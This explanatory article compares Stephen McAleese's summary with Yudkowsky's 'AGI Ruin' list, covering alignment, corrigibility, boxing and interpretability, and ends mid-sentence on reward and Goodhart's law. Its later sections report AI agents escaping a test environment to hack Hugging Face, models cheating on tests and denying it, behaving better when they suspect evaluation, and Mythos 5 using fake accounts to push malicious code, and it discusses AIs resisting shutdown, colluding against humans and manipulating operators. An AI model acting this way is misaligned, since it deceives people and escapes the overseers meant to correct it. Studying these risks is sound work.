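# Stephen McAleese's summary of Eliezer Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities"

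## Yudkowsky's list and why McAleese shortened it

*AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* is an essay that Eliezer Yudkowsky posted on 5 June 2022 on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and the risks of AI. In 43 numbered points, Yudkowsky gives his reasons for expecting artificial general intelligence (AGI) to kill everyone. On 10 June, Stephen McAleese posted *Summary of "AGI Ruin"* on the same forum, a much shorter version that rearranges the points under plain headings.

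An AGI is an AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can do. A program that plays only Go, however well, is not an AGI. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), a later post in the same debate, describes "general" intelligence as whatever lets human brains do astrophysics even though our ancestors never faced evolutionary pressure to do it.

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and by his own count had spent twenty-one years on the problem when he wrote the list. MIRI (2022) included the list in a series of that year's write-ups on the subject. McAleese is a software engineer from Dublin, and an undated forum profile describes him as a computer science student interested in AI safety research. He has since written about how many people work in the field and who funds them, and co-wrote broad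 reviews of its technical research for 2024 and 2025.

### The thesis and the bar for success

Yudkowsky's thesis is that the first AGI strong enough to be dangerous will kill everyone if it is built with anything like the methods of 2022, and that nobody is on course to change this. In his view, those methods cannot achieve *alignment*, which means getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend. McAleese gives the example of a system clever enough to cure cancer, which might also be able to devise something that wipes out humanity. If it were aligned, it would produce only the cure.

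Yudkowsky's standard for alignment is far lower than the ordinary meaning of the word. His crude test is that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment." He would accept an AGI that carries out some enormous engineering task with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. He does not ask for a mathematical proof of safety, an AI that matches human values exactly, or good answers to moral dilemmas on which reasonable people differ.

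Setting the bar so low makes the thesis more alarming, and it also gives Yudkowsky more to prove. He has to show that people will fail to build even an AGI that leaves someone alive, not only that perfect alignment is out of reach. He adds that nearly all of the difficulty lies in making extinction less than certain. He thinks a team that managed this could probably bring the risk under 5% with only slightly more effort. This is a strong claim, because it implies that the risk would drop almost all at once, and he gives no argument for it in the preamble. Anyone who expects the risk to fall gradually as methods improve will already disagree with him before reaching point 1.

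Yudkowsky says that none of the problems on the list is impossible to solve in principle. He expects that ordinary human science would solve them all given a hundred years and unlimited retries. If we had a textbook from a century in the future, with all the simple ideas that turned out to work, he guesses that people could build an aligned superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) in about six months. But he thinks we have too little time, and too few chances to fail harmlessly, to write that textbook ourselves.

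For readers who know machine learning, he illustrates this with two functions. A neural network learns by passing an error signal backwards through its layers, and each layer multiplies the signal by the slope of its "activation function". For decades most networks used the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), whose slope never exceeds one quarter. Ten such layers can shrink the signal to about a millionth of its size, ignoring the effect of the network's weights. The ReLU, which later replaced the sigmoid, is max(x, 0). Its slope is 1 for every positive input, so the signal passes through at full strength. The ReLU is simpler and works better, yet the field took decades to find and adopt it. Yudkowsky expects the builders of the first dangerous AGI to be using the equivalent of sigmoids.

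### What Yudkowsky takes for granted

In the forum text, Yudkowsky assumes that readers already accept two older ideas, and he tells anyone who does not know them to find a different introduction. He briefly defines both in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a revised web edition last updated in May 2025.

*Orthogonality* is the thesis that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. An AI might be a better chemist than any human and care only about the number of paperclips in the world. *Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that most goals give an AI reason to preserve itself and to gain resources and power. The paperclip AI would have reason to stop people from switching it off, since it would then make fewer paperclips, and to use the atoms in their bodies, even if it had no grudge against them.

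Orthogonality shows only that intelligence does not guarantee kindness, so an optimist could accept it and still expect training to produce decent goals. Instrumental convergence makes being wrong about this more dangerous, because even a goal unrelated to people would bring the AI into conflict with them. Most of the technical part of the list is about why Yudkowsky does not expect training to produce the right goal.

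### The form of the list

Three preliminary remarks, numbered −3 to −1, carry the assumptions and disclaimers above. The 43 points follow in three lettered sections.

| Part | Points | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1–9 | Why the problem is deadly and why nobody can sidestep it |
| B.1 | 10–15 | The leap from safe training to dangerous use |
| B.2 | 16–24 | Outer and inner alignment |
| B.3 | 25–33 | Reading an AI's thoughts and checking its plans |
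| B.4 | 34–36 | Other schemes, such as setting AIs against each other |
| C | 37–43 | The state of the AI safety field |

These numbers follow the 2022 forum text. MIRI's edition has a rewritten opening and a shortened Section C, and its numbering stops at 36.

Section A mostly argues that the apparent ways to avoid the danger won't work. Yudkowsky argues that human ability is not an upper limit for AI, and that a sufficiently capable system with an internet connection could get whatever physical tools it needed. He says most of the danger comes from having to succeed on the *first critical try*, the first time people run an AI capable enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned, because nobody would be left to try again. The leading developers can't solve the problem by declining to build AGI, in his view, because computer chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving. He supposes that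 two years after one group has the capability to destroy the world, five more will have it. Building only weak, safe systems also fails because somebody else will build a strong one.

Here Yudkowsky introduces the *pivotal act*, an action taken with an AGI that is large enough to stop anyone else from building one that destroys the world. His usual example is to "burn all GPUs", the chips used to train AI. He says he does not advocate this. The example shows roughly how much power is required, and he deliberately chose a slight overestimate so that he could deny recommending it. An AI that can act on this scale is dangerous whatever its makers want it for, and Yudkowsky sees no weaker act that would work. So the makers must run a system that could kill everyone without it doing so. He compares it to a nuclear core that stays safe only as long as someone actively keeps it safe.

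Yudkowsky allows one exception to the argument in Section A. In point 4, he concedes that the time limit would lift if progress in both computer hardware and software stopped completely across the whole Earth. In 2022 he treated this as something that would not happen. He has since demanded it, in an essay he posted in April 2023 titled *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*.

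Section B opens with a sarcastic question about why developers can't just treat machine learning as a genie, by writing down "be nice" as a loss function and turning up the computing power. A loss function is a number that measures how badly the system is doing, and training adjusts the system until that number is small. The section's four parts answer this question.

The first answer concerns *distributional shift*, a difference between the situations an AI was trained in and those it later meets. McAleese gives the example of cooperative behaviour, which in a weak AI is decent evidence that the AI is cooperative. A superintelligent AI could behave the same way to deceive its operators, so a test that worked during development stops working once the AI is dangerous. Developers can't solve this by training on the dangerous cases directly, because the AI would already have to be dangerous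 to learn anything from them.

The next part divides alignment in two. *Outer alignment* means that the signal developers train an AI on captures what people want. As an example of failure, McAleese describes a cleaning robot that is given the bad goal of not seeing any mess in the room and achieves it by closing its eye. *Inner alignment* means that the trained AI ends up pursuing the goal it was trained on. Yudkowsky's example of failure here is the human species. Natural selection favoured only one precisely defined thing, the passing on of genes, but it produced people who want other things, and who enjoy sex and invented contraception.

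This part also covers *corrigibility*, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. For example, a corrigible office robot fetching coffee would stop when someone pressed its off switch. Corrigibility would be a useful fallback for developers who doubt that they got the goal right. Instrumental convergence is again the obstacle. As Yudkowsky puts it, "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead." MIRI researchers tried to formally describe an agent that would allow its own shutdown without trying to cause it, but they did not succeed.

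The rest of Section B deals with proposals for preventing disaster. One is interpretability, which tries to work out what a neural network is computing by examining its internal numbers. Yudkowsky objects that in 2022 nobody could use it to find out whether a system was planning to kill people. Even if they found that it was, they still wouldn't know how to build a powerful system that wasn't. He also objects to having several AIs monitor one another, since he expects sufficiently intelligent ones to make a deal that excludes humans.

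Section C is about the people working on AI safety. Yudkowsky writes that the field makes no real progress and couldn't recognise progress if it occurred, because it attracts researchers who pick problems on which they can appear to succeed. He thinks a billion dollars would buy mostly noise, and that no organisation has a plan that holds up when he first looks at it. He allows that some of his analysis must be mistaken, "though not necessarily in a hopeful direction."

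The three sections depend on one another more than the numbered format suggests. If governments could stop AGI development for as long as they liked, researchers would have no deadline for solving the difficulties in Section B. If those difficulties turned out to be modest, the poor state of the field described in Section C would matter much less. A critic therefore doesn't need to answer all 43 points, but answering only one rarely weakens the argument much, because Yudkowsky has usually raised the same worry elsewhere.

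### Why McAleese wrote a shorter version

Yudkowsky says he tried several times to write a well-organized version of the list but failed because people have different ideas of why AGI would be survivable, and some get loudly upset if he doesn't address theirs first. He gave up and published what he calls a "poorly organized list of individual rants" because the alternative was to publish nothing.

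The complaint is fair. Yudkowsky wrote the points as replies to different imagined opponents, so he repeats himself. He denies in points 7, 11 and 30 that any weak pivotal act exists, and he mentions Facebook AI Research, his stand-in for the careless competitor, in four points. The points also vary in length. Point 8 is a single sentence (nobody can build an AI that is able to drive red cars but not blue ones), while in point 2 he goes from mail-order DNA to microscopic machines in the bloodstream, then complains that English has no proper word for useful cognitive power. A reader who already knows the debate can enjoy this, but someone who wants to check what Yudkowsky thinks about a topic such as human feedback has to search for it.

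McAleese wrote his summary because he found the original "longer and less organized than I would like it to be", and he wanted a new layout that people could read quickly and use to look up each point. He kept a short opening on the low bar for success and sorted the rest under four headings: why the problem needs solving, why it is hard, what techniques exist, and how the field is doing. LessWrong estimates that his post takes eight minutes to read. Its estimate for Yudkowsky's is half an hour or more, assuming the reader doesn't have to stop to look up terms.

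McAleese was not alone in finding the original hard to give to a newcomer. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* begins by complaining that the list is relatively long and dwells on specific technical problems at the expense of the basics. It presents ten new points instead, whereas McAleese kept Yudkowsky's own points and tried to put them in better order. His version is therefore much closer to the original, and readers can check one against the other. He reworded parts of it after a reader suggested plainer language for a general audience, so the text now online differs slightly from the one he first posted.

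## How the summary regroups the 43 points

McAleese's four headings follow Yudkowsky's sections closely enough that most points stay near the same points as in the original. But McAleese leaves out the point numbers, so readers comparing the two texts have to match points by content. The table below matches them, using the 2022 version of the list.

| Heading | Subheading, in brief | Yudkowsky's points |
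|---|---|---|
| Opening | Aligned means no existential catastrophe | Remark −2 |
| Why we need to solve the AI alignment problem | AI could far outstrip people | 1 |
| | AI alone could be very dangerous | 2 |
| | We can't just decide not to build AGI | 4 |
| | We can't just build a weak system | 5 |
| | Useful AGI is dangerous | 8, 9 |
| | We might need a pivotal act | 6, 7 |
| Why AI alignment is hard | Limited time and one chance | 3, end of 4, part of remark −1 |
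| | Human feedback would not work on an AGI | 10 |
| | Scalable alignment is hard | 10, 12, 13, 14 |
| | Several problems could arise at once | 15 |
| | Inner alignment | 16 |
| | No reliable test of an aligned output | 18 |
| | No known way to aim an AI at things in the world | 19 |
| | Human feedback is imperfect | 20 |
| | Capabilities generalize further than alignment | 21, conclusion of 22 |
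| | Corrigibility is unsolved | 23 |
| | Multipolar strategies might not work | 34, 35 |
| | AI-boxing wouldn't work | 36 |
| Alignment techniques | Two alignment techniques | 24 |
| | Problems with interpretability | 25–31, 33 |
| The AI safety field | Youngsters and veterans | 37 |
| | No real progress | 38 |
| | Alignment mindset | 39 |
| | Research talent | 40 |
| | Reading this won't make you a researcher | 41 |
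| | Not what a surviving world looks like | 42, 43 |
| No place | | 11, 17, 32 |

McAleese drops three of the points, including point 17, in which Yudkowsky says that developers have no general way to give an AI a particular inner property or to verify that it has one. McAleese partly covers verification by saying that nobody knows how to inspect an AI for dangerous motives, but he omits the claim about giving an AI the property.

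McAleese also cuts most of remark −1. He keeps the contrast with ordinary science, which gets plenty of time and unlimited retries, but leaves out Yudkowsky's statement that nothing on the list is impossible in principle. Someone who reads only the summary could mistake "Why AI alignment is hard" for an argument that no solution exists. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz condensed the list much further, to ten claims, in *On AGI Ruin* (2022), but still included the claim that the problem would be solvable with enough time and survivable failures.

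### What moved

The summary moves point 3, about the first critical try, from the opening section to the start of the technical one. This is sensible because engineers could fix most of the difficulties that follow if they could watch a system fail and try again, and the reader now learns first why Yudkowsky thinks they can't.

McAleese's placement of points 34 to 36 is odder. Yudkowsky calls these points "miscellaneous unworkable schemes", and they cover two proposals: setting AIs to watch one another, and boxing, which means cutting an AI off from the world except for a narrow channel to its operators. McAleese files both under general difficulties, although he has a heading for techniques. That leaves only point 24 and interpretability under techniques, so a reader who wants to know what people have proposed must also look in the previous section.

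The summary also leaves out the reasons Yudkowsky gives against both proposals. McAleese's one sentence on boxing ends by saying that humans are not secure, without explaining what that means. Yudkowsky explains that people in the thirteenth century who saw the design of an air conditioner still wouldn't understand why the air came out cold, because they wouldn't know the physics. We know about as little of our own minds, which are open to optical illusions and hypnosis, so a superintelligence might manipulate its operators by a method they couldn't recognise even while looking at it.

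McAleese writes that several AIs might cooperate and leave people out, but he omits Yudkowsky's explanation of how. Yudkowsky thinks that sufficiently advanced AIs, unlike people, could reason about each other's code and so make promises that the other side could verify. In his example, an AI that secretly wants staples designs a microscopic machine, and an AI that secretly wants paperclips has to check the design. The designer commits to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves the design.

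Readers need this mechanism to judge the argument, because critics dispute it. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano expects early AIs to be too messy for them to read each other's code. He adds that serious proposals don't rely on the AIs' incentives, and that developers would instead use training to select an AI that raises good objections to another AI's plans.

McAleese replaces the red and blue cars in point 8 with an example about cancer. This makes the danger easier to see, because blue cars aren't frightening, and he adds that people were clever enough to invent both chemotherapy and nuclear bombs. But his argument, that general intelligence has good and bad uses, differs slightly from Yudkowsky's claim that the methods an AI learns for one problem readily carry over to others we would rather it couldn't solve.

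*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a point-by-point review posted in April, argues that Yudkowsky's version turned out to be wrong in the way that matters, because companies spend billions of dollars training models for specific skills, and the models improve at those skills much faster than at anything else. A commenter replies that nobody can push a model far ahead in one field alone, and that models trained to be good software engineers also become good lawyers. McAleese's example holds either way, since an AI that understood human cells well enough to cure cancer would also know a good deal about how to kill them.

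### Nine points on interpretability become six

The points on reading an AI's thoughts and checking its plans show most clearly how McAleese condenses.

| Point | Yudkowsky's claim | What McAleese does with it |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | Nobody knows what the numbers inside a network mean, or whether it is planning to kill us | Keeps it |
| 26 | Learning that a medium-strength AI is planning to kill us doesn't show us how to build a strong one that isn't | Keeps it |
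| 27 | Training against a detector of bad thoughts also trains the AI to hide them | Keeps it |
| 28 | A powerful AI considers options that people can't foresee | Merges it with 29 and 30: we might not be able to evaluate a smarter AI's thoughts or plans |
| 29 | An AI's outputs act through a world that we only partly understand, so we can't see their consequences by inspecting them | Merges it |
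| 30 | People can't check any plan powerful enough to save the world before using it | Merges it and loses the main claim |
| 31 | An AI can choose its behaviour to deceive us, so watching its behaviour isn't enough | Turns it into a weakness of interpretability |
| 32 | An AI can't become powerful purely by imitating human words | Drops it |
| 33 | The AI's thoughts are utterly alien | Keeps it, but as a possibility |

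The summary subtly changes point 31. Yudkowsky warns against judging an AI by its behaviour, which is a reason to want interpretability tools, since they can examine its internal workings. But McAleese writes that interpretability might be less effective on an AI advanced enough to deceive its inspectors. This may well be true, but it comes closer to repeating point 27. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) collects anonymous comments from eight safety researchers at Google's AI laboratory. One of them makes the distinction directly, saying that with interpretability tools, people wouldn't have to depend on behaviour alone.

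Point 30 is the more serious loss. Yudkowsky argues that a plan that could save the world would have to use facts that the AI had discovered and people hadn't, because otherwise people could have come up with the plan themselves, and that they therefore couldn't foresee all its effects. If he is right, developers can't stay safe by having an AI propose plans for people to approve. McAleese's merged sentence conveys that such checking is difficult, but not that Yudkowsky thinks it is impossible for any plan that could save the world.

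Christiano thinks this claim is probably wrong. He says that in almost every area of research and development, it is much easier to verify an answer than to find one. One of the DeepMind researchers raised the same objection. A commenter on the 2026 review defends Yudkowsky on narrower grounds, arguing that people might eventually understand a design for tiny machines that destroy GPUs, but it could take them months or years to be sure that the machines would attack nothing else, and they might not have that long.

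Point 32 doesn't fit well under interpretability, which may be why McAleese left it out. Yudkowsky argues that words record only the surface of human thought, so an AI trained purely to imitate them would stay weak unless it developed an inner intelligence that worked out how people think. It would then no longer really be thinking like a human. In 2022, Christiano called this plausible but far from obvious, and put the chance that imitating human thought would be economically competitive at about 50%.

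This point is directly relevant to language models, which begin by learning to predict human text. By 2026 companies were also training them in other ways. The same commenter reads point 32 as an objection to pure imitation, a research approach that people discussed more when Yudkowsky wrote the list. A summary for newcomers could still have included the point, since many of them will assume that an AI trained on human writing must think like a person.

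### One denial instead of three

McAleese also removes a useful repetition. Yudkowsky denies three times that a weak pivotal act exists, each time in response to a different hope. In point 7, the hope is that an act could be safe because the AI is weak. He replies that stopping everyone else from building an AGI takes a lot of power. In point 30, the hope is that people could check the plan.

Point 11 addresses the hope that an AI could learn a safe skill through millions of practice runs and then use it on the real task. Yudkowsky objects that nobody gets a thousand failed attempts at burning all GPUs, because people would notice. McAleese keeps only one denial, with the reason from point 7. This is shorter, but it hides an active disagreement. Christiano cites point 11 by number and says Yudkowsky isn't addressing the kind of system people are likely to build. He expects early AIs to learn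 smaller tasks with quick feedback and then combine those abilities in large projects, which would at first involve many people.

### Corrigibility and the two approaches

Corrigibility appears in two places in the summary. Among the difficulties, McAleese calls it an unsolved problem and mentions MIRI's failed attempt to solve it. Yudkowsky makes the stronger claim that corrigibility is "anti-natural to consequentialist reasoning". Consequentialist reasoning means choosing actions for their results, and almost any AI that does this has the coffee robot's reason to avoid being switched off.

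McAleese gives this reason only in the next section, where he discusses techniques. When he calls the problem unsolved, the only evidence he has offered is MIRI's failure. Christiano considers that weak evidence. He says that society has put very little effort into the problem, and that MIRI would probably also fail at most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve.

Under techniques, McAleese describes the two approaches from point 24. The first is to build a "sovereign" AI that carries out our *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV), roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Such an AI wouldn't need an off switch, because it would want what we want. The second is to accept that the AI doesn't want exactly what we want and make it corrigible. McAleese explains that our values are probably too complex to get right in one attempt, and that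 corrigibility conflicts with the AI's reason to preserve itself. Both explanations are fair but incomplete.

McAleese leaves out why Yudkowsky put the two approaches side by side. Yudkowsky complains that people switch between them without noticing and so fool themselves about the difficulty. Suppose you tell an optimist that human values are too complicated to teach to an AI. She replies that we can always switch the AI off. You say that it will resist, and she answers that it won't if it shares our values. Each reply relies on the approach that the other objection ruled out.

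Point 24 was one of the points the DeepMind researchers disagreed with most. They didn't think people in the field often confused the approaches. They worked on corrigible systems themselves and expected that the difficulties could be overcome. So the summary omits the part of point 24 that they most wanted to dispute and keeps two short verdicts that look less controversial.

McAleese writes that we are unlikely to "encode" our values successfully, which sounds like a programmer typing them in. Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that modern AIs learn from data instead of being programmed this way. He says that human values are unteachable on the first try as well as impossible to write by hand.

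He also thinks that corrigibility is the less hopeless of the two, but compares it to training a system that has learned to add correctly to say that 222 + 222 = 555. You might succeed, but the exception would probably fail when the system met unfamiliar problems. Mowshowitz agrees about the ranking and is a little more hopeful, because some people are already corrigible in a useful sense. They care more about keeping a fair procedure for removing them than about staying. An elected official, for example, may campaign hard to keep her job and still leave when she loses. But he says people stop behaving this way once the consequences look bad enough, and he doubts that current methods would produce this kind of corrigibility in an AGI.

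### Softer claims and a stricter definition

McAleese often turns Yudkowsky's flat statements into possibilities.

| Subject | Yudkowsky | McAleese |
|---|---|---|
| Pivotal act (6) | "must execute" | "might need" |
| Sudden gains in ability (15) | "seem likely" | "could increase explosively" |
| Inner alignment (16) | "doesn't produce" | "doesn't always lead to" |
| Humans among several AIs (34) | "natural and obvious equilibrium" | "might not work" |
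| Hiring geniuses (40) | "cannot just pay" | "unlikely to work" |

An equilibrium here is a stable arrangement in which no party could do better by changing course alone. In point 34, Yudkowsky predicts that twenty superintelligences would settle into cooperating with each other and not with us. Saying that a strategy "might not work" implies that it could, but nothing in Yudkowsky's wording suggests that he thinks so.

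The change to point 16 makes the claim easier to defend. One of the DeepMind researchers strongly agreed that inner alignment doesn't come for free, but thought Yudkowsky's claim was more false than true. McAleese's "doesn't always" is close to what this researcher accepted. Christiano makes the more general complaint that Yudkowsky is far more confident than his arguments justify. If he's right, the summary reflects what Yudkowsky has shown better than it reflects what he believes. After so many "mights," a reader will probably conclude that AGI is risky, whereas Yudkowsky thinks it would be surprising if anyone survived.

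McAleese's heading "Human feedback would not work on an AGI" goes further than point 10, in which Yudkowsky rules out only learning from outputs that kill or deceive the people giving the feedback. People could still rate an AGI's harmless answers, though Yudkowsky separately objects to relying on those ratings.

McAleese's summary opens under the heading "An AI is aligned if it doesn't cause an existential catastrophe". An existential catastrophe usually means human extinction or anything else that permanently destroys humanity's prospects. This standard is stricter than Yudkowsky's crude test, which counts alignment as solved if there are any survivors. If an AI permanently took over the world but kept ten thousand people alive on a reserve, its makers would have solved alignment by Yudkowsky's test but failed by McAleese's heading.

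The stricter bar makes Yudkowsky's pessimism easier to accept, because there are more ways to fall short of it. The difference may not matter much in Yudkowsky's own scenario, where an AI that no longer needs people uses their atoms for something else. It matters more for someone like Christiano, who describes the danger as AI permanently taking power from humanity, which wouldn't have to kill everyone. The paragraph under McAleese's heading accurately gives Yudkowsky's view that even an outcome with any survivors is unlikely. But a little later McAleese describes the alignment problem as making AI act beneficially and in line with human values, which is much more than Yudkowsky asks for.

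### The safety field

McAleese keeps all seven points of Section C, and they take up about a fifth of his text, more than twice the space he gives to alignment techniques. MIRI's later edition keeps only parts of points 38 and 43 of that section, and adds the complaint that AGI developers put less effort into looking for flaws than engineers put into double-checking an ordinary bridge.

The summary conveys point 37's story of youngsters and veterans well. Young researchers start out optimistic, find the problem harder than they expected, and become cynical veterans who warn others. AGI may never produce any veterans, because the first serious failure would kill everyone, so Yudkowsky tells researchers to become cynical in advance. McAleese leaves out Yudkowsky's historical example, a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College whose organisers thought a carefully chosen group could make a significant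 advance in AI in one summer. One of the DeepMind researchers doubted the general pattern and cited drug regulators and overprotective parents as evidence that people are often too cautious.

Point 39 is about Yudkowsky's ability to notice fatal problems without anyone pointing them out. He says he doesn't know how to train this ability into others and that it probably relates to "security mindset", the habit of looking for ways a system could fail. He doesn't say whether security mindset itself can be taught. McAleese adds that it "can be taught", which makes the point sound more hopeful, while the DeepMind document labels the same point "Can't train people in security mindset".

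McAleese reports that paying geniuses from other fields millions of dollars probably won't help, and that it would be better to reward good work regardless of who does it. He leaves out Yudkowsky's concession that very able people who are genuinely interested and have done the reading, especially those in their twenties, have a better chance of contributing than a random person. Yudkowsky also wants funders to promise large payments for good work once it is done, and to treat grants for work someone might do later as a separate matter.

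McAleese presents point 41 without any reply. In it, Yudkowsky argues that a core researcher is someone who could have written the list unprompted, and he takes it as a bad sign that nobody else did. Christiano does answer it, saying that other people had different priorities and that a report by his organisation, the Alignment Research Center, describes at least ten difficulties of the same type and severity as those on the list, about half of which Yudkowsky also covers.

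### What a reader gains and loses

The headings make it much faster to find a topic, but the two on human feedback are separated by five others. The space McAleese gives each point can also mislead. Inner alignment gets one eleven-word sentence, although Yudkowsky says it is enough by itself to defeat whole categories of proposals. The DeepMind document is better for looking up a point in the original, because it keeps Yudkowsky's numbers and gives each one a short label.

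Mowshowitz wanted someone to write a properly organised version without the rants, for readers who need one. But he wanted the original to keep them, because they show how Yudkowsky sees the situation and how badly he thinks it is going. McAleese cuts nearly all of the rants. One exception is the longest quotation he keeps, in which Yudkowsky writes that he tried very hard to replace himself before his health got worse, "and yet here I am writing this."

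## The main arguments: one try, and outer and inner alignment

### Practising on weak systems

If a chatbot gives someone bad medical advice, its developer can mark the answer as bad and adjust the model to make it less likely to give that answer again. Yudkowsky argues that this can't work for outputs that kill or deceive the people rating them, so developers would have to train an AI while it is still weak and rely on it to keep behaving well once it is strong.

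He gives several reasons why the lesson might not last. A stronger AI has options that a weaker one never had, so some problems will appear only once they are dangerous. Others may come back after developers thought they had fixed them. If the AI's abilities grow quickly, several problems could also arrive at about the same time. It matters how many there are. If there were ten, and developers had a 90% chance of catching each one in advance, they would catch all ten only about 35% of the time. (This assumes that the problems are independent. One good method might catch several.)

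McAleese gets most of this chain across in a few short paragraphs. He keeps the concession in point 3 that people can learn from weaker systems, since he says that developers can notice and patch problems in anything short of an AGI. But he writes as though the one chance comes with the first AGI, whereas Yudkowsky means the first system that could kill everyone. One example in MIRI's edition is an AI that can hack into enough computers to build something smarter than itself. People might call a system an AGI well before it could do that, and surviving such a system wouldn't refute Yudkowsky.

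A break-in from July 2026 shows the difference. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news article, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents could break into other people's computers, but they didn't build a smarter successor, and everyone survived and could learn from the incident.

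McAleese leaves out a remedy that Yudkowsky considers in point 13. Researchers could predict which problems will appear later and deliberately produce them early, in a weak system. Yudkowsky doubts this would be enough, because researchers would have to predict all the lethal problems, reproduce them realistically, and find solutions that still worked on a much stronger AI.

Safety testers now do a lot of this. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave three Anthropic models opportunities to sabotage safety research and found no sabotage. But it warned that its method might not catch sophisticated models, which might attempt sabotage only when they were confident of success. Yudkowsky makes nearly the same point in item 14, where he says an AI first seriously considers overthrowing its makers when it fully expects to win.

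McAleese also changes the reason for expecting several failures at once. He describes a "recursively self-improving AI", which keeps making itself smarter at an explosive rate. In point 15, Yudkowsky argues from human history, in which most technology arrived in a rush after tens of thousands of years, and doesn't mention self-improvement. A reader who doubts that AIs will rapidly improve themselves could therefore reject McAleese's version too easily.

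Paul Christiano objects that focusing on the first critical try undervalues all the non-critical ones. A commenter on his reply agrees and adds that companies may have to solve some alignment problems before they can sell anything, since nobody can run a power grid with an AI that keeps acting unsafely. The commenter also expects AIs to attempt deception before they are good at it, which would give people a chance to practise dealing with it.

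Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, developed the objection in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, his 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Shlegeris is sympathetic to the claim that a superintelligence built with today's methods, in a world like today's, would kill everyone. But he expects the world to be quite different by then, because researchers will have stronger AIs to help them and will be used to seeing AIs misbehave in ways that do noticeable harm. He says Yudkowsky and Soares need to show that a superintelligence would still kill everyone despite these changes, and that they hardly try to do so in the book.

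A commenter on the review replies that alignment research is still at the alchemy stage, and that Shlegeris is counting on AI assistance to take it from there to the equivalent of a successful first moon landing in about three years. The commenter finds this plan "only moderately crazy".

Yudkowsky accepts that we can learn something from weak systems, so the disagreement is about how much of it will still apply to strong ones. That depends partly on which problems, such as his example of deception, show up early.

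### Deception came early

In point 13, Yudkowsky describes an AI that changes its behaviour to look more aligned than it is, a problem he says will appear "at the superintelligent level". He roughly guesses that about half of the alignment problems of superintelligence would first appear after this one, since we might treat it as the median if we know nothing else about the order in which problems arrive. McAleese keeps deception as an example but leaves out the guess.

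Yudkowsky was wrong about the capability level at which deception appears, at least for simple kinds of deception. Models that aren't superintelligent already show it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five leading models AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked. In separate tests, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview was much more likely than the earlier Opus 4.6 to produce outputs that misrepresented its own reasoning. Opus 4.7 didn't appear to do this.

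Someone defending point 13 could rightly say that lying about a shortcut is far from patiently faking good values for years. But the optimists predicted that clumsy deception would appear first, and it has. Yudkowsky's guess that deception is the median problem holds up better, because it concerns the order in which problems appear. If the guess is right and deception has already arrived, half of the problems are still to come. The number deserves little weight, though, because Yudkowsky picked deception for its importance and not at random.

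In December 2026, AISI also warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving AI are declining. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say that some are weakening faster than the team expected. In one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an evaluation. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, gives the same figure.

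A model doesn't deceive anyone by suspecting a test, just as a driver doesn't deceive the examiner by knowing she is taking one. The 96% figure also doesn't measure how often the model suspects a test during ordinary use. If it suspects one nearly everywhere, it may have little reason to behave differently after release. The worrying case is an AI that can distinguish tests from ordinary use and behaves well only in tests.

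There is some evidence that a model can behave differently when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut, then added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

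Anthropic has also looked for evaluation awareness inside Mythos 5.2. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43% of the company's audit transcripts were scored as showing that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether those choices became better or worse.

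In an AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer into approving malicious code. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model says it thinks the situation is simulated.

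Early warning therefore helps developers but also makes their later tests harder to interpret. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Better training may have fixed the problem, or the models may have become better at recognising tests.

Apollo Research, an outside tester, had met this difficulty earlier in the year. It found no egregious misalignment in Claude Opus 4.6, but *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* notes that the model voiced so much suspicion of being in a test that Apollo couldn't properly assess its alignment. Good results become less reassuring as models get better at spotting tests, though developers can still learn from a bad result that something is wrong.

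### What a reward measures

Points 18 to 20 describe problems that would remain even if developers could make an AI pursue exactly the goal they trained it on. A reward is a number that a person or program assigns based on what the AI did. The AI can raise that number by doing good work, but also by fooling or replacing the person or program that assigns it.

McAleese connects this to Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." which Yudkowsky doesn't mention there. To see why the law holds in a simple model, suppose a rater gives an answer the score R = V + E, where V is the answer's real value and E is the rater's error. If V and E are independent and follow bell curves of the same width around zero, then on average half of any high score is error. A system that searches through more answers for a higher score will tend to find a better answer, but also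 one with a bigger error.

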